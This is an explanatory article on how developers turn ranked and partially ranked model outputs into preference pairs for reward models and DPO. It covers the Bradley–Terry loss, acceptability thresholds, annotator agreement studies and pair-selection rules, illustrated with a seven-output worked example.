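# Building preference pairs from ranked and unranked model outputs, and how the choice of pairs affects learning

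## Sampled outputs, preference pairs and the models trained on them

Developers use preference pairs to teach a language model what people like and dislike in its answers. Each pair contains two outputs that a model produced for the same prompt, with the better one marked "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Developers usually use these pairs late in training, when the model can already write fluently and follow instructions to some degree. The best-known family of methods that relies on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

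Pairs are useful because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes preference data as a proxy for what people value, which developers cannot express as a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes). They collect people's judgements and train on those instead.

### Why annotators compare outputs

Annotators can compare two outputs without sharing a rating scale, because they only have to say which is better. If they instead rate each output from 1 to 5, one annotator may give a 3 where another would give the same output a 4. The average rating then depends on the annotators' habits as well as the output's quality.

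In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from scores when a program with access to the true reward, rather than a person, supplied the feedback. This was probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

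*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested, under matched conditions, whether people agree more when they compare items or when they rate them. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Every expert both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. These results are for paintings and may not hold for text. A smaller study of image captions with eight participants, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), also favours comparisons, and its raters worked faster when they compared.

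The pattern seems to hold when AI models do the judging. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges assessed six candidate responses in each of 300 situations. They agreed on which of two candidates was better 87.7% of the time when they compared candidates directly with a human reference, and 74.6% of the time when they scored each candidate separately. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often (73% versus 63–69%).

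Comparisons can still be unreliable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their trained annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which they considered high for such a complex task. Comparisons also lack an absolute standard, so Zhao and colleagues had to reintroduce the ratings to place their paintings on a meaningful scale.

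### From a prompt to a trained model

A model generates several different responses, called sampled outputs, to a prompt. An annotator judges them, the developer converts the judgement into preference pairs, and a training algorithm adjusts a model to fit the pairs.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early version of the method for language. The researchers gathered summaries of each Reddit post from several sources, including the current model, its earlier version and a reference summary, and asked evaluators to pick the better of two. Ouyang and colleagues used the method to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. To get more comparisons each time an annotator read a prompt, they showed four to nine outputs at once, asked for a ranking and split it into pairs. Other schemes collect only a partial ranking, such as an order among the acceptable outputs.

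The pairs are then used to train a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that produces a single number, the score of an output for a given prompt. In the final step, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Annotators preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

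In the Manning edition of his textbook, Lambert lists two main challenges with preference data. Collecting it is expensive and hard to organise, and the judgements need to be about outputs of the model being trained, so old pairs from another model are an imperfect substitute.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from "this one is better" to a numerical score, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every output y a reward r(y), and the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

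P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the first reward increases relative to the second. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference in two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose a model has produced seven outputs for one prompt, A to G, with the rewards listed below. The rewards govern the annotators' choices, but neither the annotators nor the developer can see them.

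| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

C and D differ by 0.5, so an annotator prefers C with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62, only slightly above chance. D and E differ by 1.5, which raises the probability to σ(1.5) = 0.82. For A against G, it is σ(5.5) = 0.996, so about one judgement in 250 would favour G.

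People tend to agree more often on which output is better when the difference in quality is larger. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which people compared summaries from several systems with those from the same baseline. Two people agreed on the better summary 65% of the time when the system was close to the baseline in quality and won 58% of its comparisons. Agreement rose to 87% for a clearly worse system, which won 17%.

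A reward model learns by running the formula in reverse. It gives its own scores to the two outputs of a pair, and training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r now stands for the reward model's scores. The loss is small when the model already scores the chosen output well above the rejected one, and large when it has them the wrong way round. A reward model that had recovered the hidden rewards exactly would have a loss of 0.47 on the pair C and D (with C chosen), 0.20 on D and E, and 0.004 on A and G.

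The slope of this loss, which has size 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), determines how strongly a pair moves the scores. At the end of learning, when the scores match the hidden rewards, the slopes for the same three pairs have sizes 0.38, 0.18 and 0.004. When the reward model still gives every output the same score, the size is 0.5 for every pair, whatever the hidden rewards are.

The Bradley–Terry model is a strong assumption that can fail in at least two ways. First, it implies that reward differences add up. If C's reward is 0.5 higher than D's and D's is 1.5 higher than E's, then C's must be 2.0 higher than E's, which gives C a 0.88 probability of being preferred to E. No set of rewards can fit annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Second, the model implies that annotators almost never make mistakes when the difference is large enough. Christiano and colleagues did not believe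 this of human raters, so they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the probability that A is preferred to G from 0.996 to 0.946, but barely changes the probability that C is preferred to D (0.62 to 0.61).

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what happens when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. It proves that minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the annotators' true preference probabilities, with each pair of outputs weighted by how often it appears in the data. If no set of rewards fits every pair, training produces a compromise that is influenced most by the pairs the developer included most often. The choice of pairs can therefore affect the scores that a reward model learns even when every label is honest.

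### Why only differences within a prompt count

Both the probability and the loss depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to all seven hidden rewards raises A to 13.0 and G to 7.5 but leaves every probability unchanged. Subtracting 10 also leaves the probabilities unchanged, although even A then has a reward of −7.0. No number of comparisons among the seven could reveal which of these cases is true, because an annotator who prefers A to B may think both are excellent or both are useless.

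A different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the predicted preferences, because annotators compare outputs only with others for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt x, and equivalent functions predict exactly the same preferences. The pairs therefore can't be used to tell whether an output with a reward of 3.0 on one prompt is better than an output with a reward of 2.0 on another. In practice, developers set the overall level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero.

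The missing reward level matters less for training a language model than for judging whether an output is good enough to show to a user. Rafailov and colleagues also show that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best language model in the final step of training, because a bonus that every answer to a prompt receives doesn't favour any of them.

The spacing of the rewards, unlike their level, affects annotators' choices. Doubling all seven hidden rewards would raise the probability of C over D from 0.62 to 0.73. But to notice this, a developer needs many judgements of the same pair, or of similar pairs on other prompts. A single judgement records only which output was preferred, so "C over D" and "A over G" look the same in the data, although the hidden difference in reward is eleven times as large in the second.

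### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the final step of RLHF, which seeks high reward but charges a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. (A policy, in this literature, is a language model viewed as a set of probabilities over outputs; the reference policy is the model as it was before preference training.) The best solution to that problem has a known form:

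π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is nearly impossible to compute for a real language model because it is a sum over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another for the same prompt. The remaining term, called the implicit reward, is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability for an output and the reference policy's. DPO substitutes the implicit reward for r in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model to reduce that loss.

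The seven outputs show what this means. Let β be 1, and imagine that A to G are the only possible outputs and that the reference policy gives each the same probability, 14.3%. The best policy for the hidden rewards is then:

| Output | Hidden reward | Probability under the best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 56.2% | 1.37 |
| B | 2.0 | 20.7% | 0.37 |
| C | 1.5 | 12.5% | −0.13 |
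| D | 1.0 | 7.6% | −0.63 |
| E | −0.5 | 1.7% | −2.13 |
| F | −1.0 | 1.0% | −2.63 |
| G | −2.5 | 0.2% | −4.13 |

Every implicit reward is lower than the hidden one by log Z(x), which is 1.63, so the differences between rewards are unchanged, and C's is still 0.5 higher than D's. D's hidden reward is positive, but its probability falls by almost half because the total probability is fixed and more of it goes to better outputs.

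DPO thus uses the same data as a reward model, prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected output, and fits them with the same loss. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore run their experiments on comparisons that others had already collected, including the Reddit summaries and 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. The slope of the loss, which sets the weight of each pair, is also the same. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, the pairs that the model still gets wrong have the most weight.

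A reward model, once trained, scores new outputs that appear in no pair. Standard DPO samples no new outputs during training, so it learns only from those in the pairs and has no later step that could make up for a poor selection.

### Twenty-one possible pairs

Seven outputs allow 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, from near-ties such as C and D to the widest gap, A and G. A developer could have every pair labelled, but labels cost far more than outputs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore proposes generating a larger pool of outputs for each prompt and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. The developer also has to work out which pairs can be built from an annotator's judgement. Even when the labels come from an existing ranking, the developer still has to decide which of the resulting pairs to train on.

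## Ranking the acceptable outputs and grouping the rest

An annotator who sees several outputs for one prompt can first divide them into acceptable and unacceptable groups, then rank the acceptable outputs from best to worst and leave the unacceptable ones unranked.

The annotator splits the outputs into an acceptable group P and an unacceptable group N, then ranks the outputs in P without ties, p₁ > p₂ > … > pₖ. Every output in P counts as better than every output in N, and the outputs in N are not ranked against each other.

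Suppose an annotator accepts every output from A to G with a hidden reward above zero and makes no mistakes. The judgement is then

A > B > C > D | E, F, G

where the bar marks the threshold. This is a partial ranking, because it settles most of the 21 possible pairs but none of those among E, F and G.

The rule that every acceptable output beats every unacceptable one is reliable only if the annotator applies the same standard in both steps. If the guidelines define "acceptable" as safe and "better" as more helpful, a very helpful but dangerous answer ranks below a dull, harmless one. A developer may well want that result, but the pairs across the two groups then reflect safety, while the ranking of acceptable outputs reflects helpfulness.

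### Other ways to record a judgement

The table shows how an annotator might record an opinion of the seven outputs in six different formats.

| Format | What the annotator records | Order of C and D | Order of E and F | Which outputs are good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | A > B > C > D > E > F > G | C first | E first | Unknown |
| Single best choice | A | None | None | Unknown |
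| Tiers with ties | A; then B, C, D; then E, F, G | Tied | Tied | Unknown |
| Individual ratings | A 5, B 4, C 4, D 3, E 2, F 2, G 1 | C first | Tied | Known if the developer sets a cut-off |
| Two-way comparison with a "both bad" option | C over D; E and F both bad | C first | None | Partly known |
| Acceptable outputs ranked, the rest grouped | A > B > C > D; E, F, G rejected | C first | None | Known |

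Annotators for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, ranked four completions from best to worst. They could mark a tie only in exceptional cases, after trying to separate the completions by secondary criteria. A full ranking like this records that one completion is better than another, but not that both are useless.

Tiered rankings most resemble the partial ranking. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them in *EditScore* to build a benchmark for reward models that judge edited images. For each editing instruction, experts saw five outputs sampled at random from a pool generated by 11 editing models. They ranked the outputs separately for how well they followed the instruction, how well they preserved the rest of the image, and overall quality, and could put outputs of similar quality in the same tier. In the paper's notation, 3|12|45 means that output 3 is best, outputs 1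 and 2 tie for second, and outputs 4 and 5 tie for last.

Two experts worked on each set and discussed it until they agreed on a ranking. Luo and colleagues report that this improved convergence between annotators compared with independent labelling, by 12.12% in judgements about preserving the image. Rankings from a single pair of experts matched the majority vote of the full expert pool more than 97% of the time. The finished benchmark has 3,072 preference pairs, all between outputs in different tiers.

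If A to G were numbered 1 to 7, the partial ranking would be 1|2|3|4|567 in this notation, but the notation would misrepresent it in two ways. A bar means only that the outputs before it are better than those after it, so all five images in a set might be excellent or all might be failures. Luo and colleagues also exclude pairs within a tier because the experts judged those outputs equal, whereas an annotator who rejects E, F and G has not judged them equal.

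A two-way comparison can also include a threshold for acceptability. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) gave annotators two responses and six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for responses so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. Choosing a winner therefore implies that at least one response was worth considering, but not necessarily both.

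In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators gave search results absolute grades and also ranked those with the same grade. They graded each document by answering four yes-or-no questions of increasing strictness, from whether it matched the topic to whether it answered the query completely. The strictest question they answered "yes" to set the grade. When the grades left two lists of results tied, the annotator's ranking of equally graded documents could break the tie. The threshold-and-ranking format also starts with an absolute judgement, but it has only two grades and ranks only the outputs with the higher grade.

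### What a missing order can mean

Two outputs may have no recorded order for at least three reasons: the annotator judged them equal, nobody compared them, or the annotator found them impossible to compare, for instance because one answers the wrong question and the other breaks off halfway.

A judgement of equality is evidence that two rewards are close. The Davidson model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that Zhao and colleagues fitted to their experts' judgements of paintings, includes the probability of a tie:

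P(tie) = ν · e^((r + r′)/2) / (e^r + e^(r′) + ν · e^((r + r′)/2))

Here r and r′ are the two rewards, and ν expresses how readily annotators declare ties. If ν is 1, the probability of a tie falls from 33% when the rewards are equal to 24% when they differ by 2 and 12% when they differ by 4. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two rewards together.

If nobody compared two outputs, the developer has no evidence about which is better and should leave the pair out. Leaving it out also seems safest when the outputs are impossible to compare. The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a single number, so it cannot represent two outputs without an order.

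The annotator did not rank the outputs within the unacceptable group, so treating them as equal would introduce an error. The hidden rewards of E and G differ by 2.0, so annotators who compared them would prefer E 88% of the time, not the 50% that equality implies.

Some annotation forms make it impossible to tell why an annotator marked two responses as equal. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how well human and AI evaluators agree across languages, annotators had to pick the better response if both were good. They could answer "both are equal" only if they could not analyse the responses, or if both were blunders or garbage. The answer did not record which of these applied.

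The *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) describes a search competition whose organisers kept these cases apart. Assessors marked documents as relevant or not, and had separate options for documents that were too hard to assess and topics they did not know. They judged only part of the material, including the first 20 results of every ranking in one of the two tasks. A document further down might have no judgement, which does not mean it was irrelevant.

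Averaging can also create ties that no annotator chose. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted annotators to look for small differences. They then took the mean of the three most similar judgements of each pair and rounded it to the nearest whole number. For example, two slight preferences for one response and one slight preference for the other give a rounded mean of zero. The rounded mean was zero for 22% of the samples, which they excluded as low-confidence preferences instead of treating them as ties.

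### What the threshold adds and saves

The threshold gives some information about the overall reward level, which comparisons do not. The annotator would accept every output if all seven hidden rewards were 10 higher, and would reject every output if they were 10 lower.

However, the threshold gives only a rough idea of the level of quality. It places D above zero and E below it, but D could be barely acceptable or very good. The threshold's position also depends on the annotator, so it indicates quality only by that person's standard.

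The other advantage is that annotators don't have to order the failures, but how much work this saves depends on how many outputs fail. If an annotator ranks outputs by comparing two at a time, a full order of seven outputs can require 13 comparisons. Accepting or rejecting each of the seven and then ordering the four acceptable ones takes seven yes-or-no decisions and up to five comparisons, for a total of at most 12 judgements. The saving is small unless the yes-or-no decisions are much quicker than comparisons. With 16 outputs, of which four are acceptable, a full order can require 45 comparisons or more, while sorting out the acceptable outputs and ordering them takes at most 21 judgements. The annotator has to read every output in either case.

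The time needed for direct comparisons grows quickly with the number of items. In Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and only 7 on ratings. A single comparison did not take unusually long, since experts' median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair, against 12 to 46 seconds per painting for ratings. But each expert had 612 pairs to compare and only 50 paintings to rate.

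If a model produces mostly bad outputs, knowing that failure E is better than failure G could help it improve. The format leaves out this information on the assumption that annotators' time is better spent on the acceptable outputs. That assumption is more plausible for a model that already answers most prompts well.

### A real case: ranking helpful critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI collected judgements in almost exactly this format. They trained language models to write critiques of summaries, so that people could find flaws they would otherwise miss. Labelers saw a passage, several questions about it and one model-written answer to each question. A model generated 8 to 16 critiques of each answer. The labelers marked which critiques were valid and helpful, then ranked the helpful ones.

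Saunders and colleagues used the yes-or-no judgements but did not end up using the ranking. Their dataset contains 41,724 of these judgements for training and 5,096 for testing on the main summarization task. The model learned from them to estimate the probability that a labeler would call a critique helpful, and the researchers used this estimate to select the best of several critiques.

They later suspected that this estimate favoured nit-picky critiques over severe ones, since a trivial but correct objection can also pass the threshold. This could explain why, in experiments where the model had to tell honest answers from misleading ones, scoring an answer by its most helpful critique worked less well than asking the model directly whether the answer contained flaws. They expected a model trained on severity or on preferences between critiques to do better. The unused ranking might have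 supplied some of those preferences, but they did not test this.

They also tried a stricter threshold for some of the data, asking labelers to mark critiques that were "clearly helpful" and not nit-picky. This separates trivial critiques from serious ones without requiring a full ranking, but it gives labelers another boundary to disagree about.

### How well annotators agree on the threshold

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences only when those preferences suit the situation. To measure agreement about which outputs were acceptable, Lu and colleagues had two annotators independently judge 400 situations, each with four candidate replies. The annotators selected all the replies they found acceptable, without ranking them. They could also mark that they were uncertain, which Lu and colleagues kept separate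 from finding nothing acceptable.

The two annotators chose exactly the same set in 62.0% of the situations. After leaving out five situations in which at least one annotator was uncertain, Lu and colleagues found that the two agreed on 87.72% of individual replies. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.728. Both annotators found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and at least one found none in 46.

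The gap between 87.72% and 62.0% is close to what independent disagreements would produce. If the annotators agreed on each reply independently with probability 0.877, they would agree on all four replies 59% of the time, and on all seven 40% of the time if there were seven. Annotators are therefore likely to disagree often about the exact boundary of the acceptable group, even when they agree about most individual outputs.

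PairPref's replies may have been easier to judge than ordinary samples because Lu and colleagues built each set to contain one reply that followed the preference, two that departed from it and one that addressed an unrelated task. Several outputs from the same model would probably be more alike, and more of them would fall near the threshold.

Annotators for *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable responses, judged whether responses were acceptable over several rounds, in which the researchers had them label ambiguous cases. Over those rounds, the share of cases on which all annotators agreed fell from 67.93% to 45.79%, and Krippendorff's α, which corrects agreement for chance, fell from 0.51 to 0.28. This suggests that a threshold that works well for clearly good and clearly bad outputs can become unreliable when most outputs are borderline.

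Annotators may still find it easier to recognise bad outputs than to tell very good ones apart. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two of 15 native Korean speakers rated each model response from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer. They gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, but they commonly agreed on which responses were poor and often differed on which were of high quality. This supports using a threshold to remove failures, but annotators may then spend the time they save on ranking the good outputs, where they agree least.

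### Comparisons, ratings and ties above the threshold

Above the threshold, annotators have to compare outputs directly. A study by Zhao and colleagues gives some reason to prefer this to deriving an order from individual ratings. The researchers converted each expert's ratings into comparisons: the higher-rated painting won, and equal ratings counted as a tie. All five experts in a category agreed on 28.7% of the converted outcomes, and on 42.4% when they compared the same pairs directly. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement among several people beyond chance, was 0.306 for the converted ratings and 0.373 for the direct comparisons.

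*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) found a similar difference among crowd workers, who agreed on 57.3% of labels when they compared two responses and 44.2% when they scored one at a time. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, which depends on how many options each question offers, so the real advantage of comparing responses may be smaller.

The strict order also excludes ties. Zhao and colleagues let their experts declare ties, which they did in anywhere from 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. This doesn't show that forced choices would be more accurate, since an expert who finds two paintings hard to distinguish might guess if ties aren't allowed. In the example, an annotator who had to choose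 would put D ahead of C 38% of the time.

In early experiments, Wang and colleagues turned ratings of individual responses into preferences and found the result "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry reward models. They suggest that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them, and that a five-point scale misses small differences. Their data support the point about the scale, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

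Training on the ratings directly worked slightly better than training on the comparisons alone. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, a model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Starting from the same model, Wang and colleagues trained others on the comparisons, and these scored between 91.5 and 92.7. The best model trained on the ratings and then on the comparisons scored 93.7, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1. The differences are small, but they suggest that converting ratings into preference pairs loses information that a model can use when it learns from the ratings directly, and that absolute and relative judgements complement each other.

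This also applies to the acceptable and unacceptable groups, because sorting outputs by a threshold is the same as rating them on a two-point scale. A pair with one output from each group is therefore derived from ratings, even though the annotator saw both outputs together. The ranking captures small differences that the two-point scale misses, but only among the acceptable outputs.

### Nothing acceptable, everything acceptable and different thresholds

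If an annotator rejects all seven outputs without ranking them, they yield no preference pairs, but the rejection does show that the model failed on the prompt. A developer who discards such prompts loses the ones where the model most needs to improve, and the remaining pairs come disproportionately from prompts it already handles fairly well.

Annotators for *PLLuM* wrote their own answer if none of the four completions was satisfactory, and developers could later use it as a target for the model. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers who had rejected every critique whether any helpful critique existed, and let them write one. This distinguishes cases where the model missed a flaw from cases where the answer had none. Wang and colleagues excluded judgements that neither response was valid. Luo and colleagues filtered their separate training data in a similar way. They had GPT-4.1 score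 five outputs for each editing task and removed tasks whose best score suggested that the edit was unachievable.

A developer can also sample more outputs for the prompt or ask the annotator to rank the failures in this case only. Ranking the failures takes the effort that grouping them would have saved, but their order is most useful here because it is the only order available.

If an annotator accepts every output, the format becomes a full ranking with the added information that even G is acceptable. There are no cross-group pairs, and the annotator has to order all seven outputs, including those that hardly differ. A stricter threshold would reduce the work but leave some acceptable outputs unordered.

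When two annotators have different thresholds, their judgements can still be compatible. Suppose a second annotator orders the outputs in the same way as the first but accepts only those with a hidden reward above 1.75. The two judgements are

A > B > C > D | E, F, G

A > B | C, D, E, F, G

No pair has opposite orders in the two records. The stricter annotator just doesn't rank C against D or E. But if the developer reads a missing order as equality, the judgements conflict, because C and G then count as equally good in the second record although their hidden rewards are 4.0 apart. The labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" also conflict for C and D, which matters if the developer uses them to decide what to show users.

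Guidelines and examples may not be enough to align raters' thresholds. Zhao and colleagues gave their experts reference paintings for every point on the rating scale to consult throughout the rating session. The experts' average ratings still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although some of this spread may be because they judged different categories of painting. If a developer counted ratings of 3 and above as acceptable, the strictest expert would probably reject many paintings that the most generous would accept.

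## Turning a partial ranking into pairs

Reward models and DPO learn from pairs, so a developer who has collected partial rankings must first split them into pairs. The number of pairs depends on how many outputs the annotator accepted and ranked (m) and how many they rejected without ranking (u).

Any two acceptable outputs form a pair. The best one beats m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on down to zero, which adds up to m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Each acceptable output also beats all u unacceptable ones, which gives another m × u cross-group pairs. The unacceptable group yields no pairs of its own because its outputs have no order. The total is

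m(m − 1)/2 + m × u

In the example, the annotator ranked A to D and rejected E, F and G, so m is 4 and u is 3. This gives 6 + 12 = 18 of the 21 possible pairs. The missing ones are E–F, E–G and F–G.

To count the pairs in a ranking with tiers, the developer multiplies the sizes of every two tiers and adds up the products. The ranking 3|12|45, from the image-editing benchmark by Luo and colleagues, has tiers of one, two and two outputs. It yields (1 × 2) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 8 of 10 possible pairs, leaving out the two pairs within a tier, 1–2 and 4–5. The same formula works for the partial ranking, which has four tiers of one output each and a last tier of three.

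The next table shows how the total for seven outputs changes with the number that the annotator rejects.

| Rejected outputs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs among acceptable outputs | 21 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-group pairs | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| All pairs | 21 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 0 |

Rejecting one output loses no information about order, because there is no other rejected output to compare it with. The loss stays small until about half of the outputs are rejected, and then rises quickly.

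### Wins and losses in the 18 pairs

| Output | Beats | Loses to | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E, F, G | None | 6 | 0 |
| B | C, D, E, F, G | A | 5 | 1 |
| C | D, E, F, G | A, B | 4 | 2 |
| D | E, F, G | A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| E, F and G (each) | None | A, B, C, D | 0 | 4 |

Two thirds of the pairs are cross-group pairs. The hidden rewards in these pairs differ by 3.2 on average, compared with only 1.1 in pairs of acceptable outputs. Most of the data therefore trains a model to tell good outputs from bad ones, and only six pairs train it to distinguish among good outputs.

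The table also shows how training begins. When a reward model still gives every output the same score, each pair pushes the chosen output's score up and the rejected output's score down with equal strength. If the model could move each score separately, the net push on an output would be proportional to its wins minus its losses: +6 for A, +4 for B, +2 for C, 0 for D and −4 for each of E, F and G. D initially gets no net push, even though the annotator accepted it.

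The same seven outputs recur throughout, so the 18 pairs contain less information than 18 separate comparisons would, and a model can overfit them.

### When the annotator accepts none, one or all of the outputs

If the annotator accepts nothing, m is 0 and the prompt yields no pairs. If the annotator accepts only A, all six pairs have A as the chosen output and come from the threshold, because there is nothing to rank. If the annotator accepts everything, all 21 pairs come from the ranking.

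*UCPO* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same cases in route planning, where a program can evaluate the outputs. A neural network proposes several solutions to a problem such as planning deliveries within customers' time windows. Solutions that meet every constraint rank above those that don't, and among the solutions that meet them all, cheaper ones rank higher. When no solution meets the constraints, the method pairs the least bad one with each of the others. This happens only very early in training, before the network has found any valid solution.

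A developer could use this fallback for prompts on which every output fails. If an annotator rejects all seven outputs and then picks the least bad one, the developer gets six pairs instead of none. But the chosen output is still a bad answer, so these pairs teach the model only to avoid worse ones.

### Rules that keep only some of the pairs

Developers often train on a small selection of the possible pairs. The table shows the common rules for choosing these pairs, applied to the example. Where a rule allows more than one choice, the last column gives the average over all the choices.

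| Rule | Pairs from the example | Number of pairs | Average difference in hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Every pair with an order | 18 | 2.5 |
| Best-versus-worst | A with one of E, F, G | 1 | 4.3 |
| Best against a random other | A with one of B to G | 1 | 2.9 |
| Best against every other | A with each of B to G | 6 | 2.9 |
| Neighbours in rank | A–B, B–C, C–D, and D with each of E, F, G | 6 | 1.5 |
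| Top two against bottom two | A and B, each with a different one of E, F, G | 2 | 3.8 |
| Score difference above 1.0 | All except A–B, B–C, B–D and C–D | 14 | 3.0 |

The rules produce very different pairs from the same judgement. Pairs with a wide difference between outputs have more reliable labels but aren't necessarily more useful for training, so a rule that favors them may not produce the best model.

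**Best-versus-worst** pairing needs a single worst output, which the partial ranking doesn't have, so the developer has to pick one of E, F and G at random. Numerical scores avoid this problem unless they tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 models sampled several responses and used a reward model's scores to select the best and the worst.

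In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used a detailed version of this rule to train a family of Japanese language models with DPO. They sampled four responses to each prompt and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If several responses tied for the lowest score, they selected up to two of them at random, so one prompt could give two pairs. If several tied for the highest score, they selected one.

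They then kept only pairs in which the best response scored above 6, the scores differed by at least 2, and neither final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. For safety prompts, where the judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the best response had to score above 3 and the scores had to differ by at least 1. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

Like the threshold for acceptability, the minimum score excludes prompts on which even the best response is poor. The minimum difference also removes prompts on which all four responses are about equally good. The length limit is there because a model may learn to write longer answers instead of better ones if the chosen answers are usually longer.

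If a judge gave A the highest of the seven scores and E, F and G the same lowest score, this procedure would pair A with two of those three, provided the pairs passed the filters.

**Best against others.** Pairing A with another output chosen at random gives a cross-group pair half the time. Fang and colleagues pair the best solution with every other one, which produces N − 1 pairs from N solutions instead of N(N − 1)/2. They also average the loss separately over valid and invalid solutions, so that a large number of failures doesn't outweigh the comparisons among good solutions. A developer could do the same with the 18 pairs by giving each of the 12 cross-group pairs half the weight of a pair from the acceptable group.

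The six pairs of neighbours in rank are enough to reconstruct all 18. For example, A must beat G because A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats G. But the six include the pairs that annotators find hardest. An annotator judging B–C or C–D separately would pick the better output only 62% of the time.

**Top few against bottom few.** Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* for a model that removes noise from speech recordings. The model produced 32 versions of each recording, and a program that predicts listeners' ratings scored them. The four highest-scoring versions became the chosen outputs and the four lowest-scoring became the rejected ones. Li and colleagues count these as four pairs, although pairing every top version with every bottom one would give 16. In the example, the top three and bottom three outputs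 could likewise give either three or nine pairs.

Four pairs produced no better speech quality than one pair of the best and worst versions. Li and colleagues also tried using the original clean recording as the chosen output. This hardly helped. On recordings without echo, the predicted rating rose from 3.91 to 3.92, compared with 4.17 when both outputs came from the model. They suggest this added little because the model's ordinary training already pushed it toward the clean recording.

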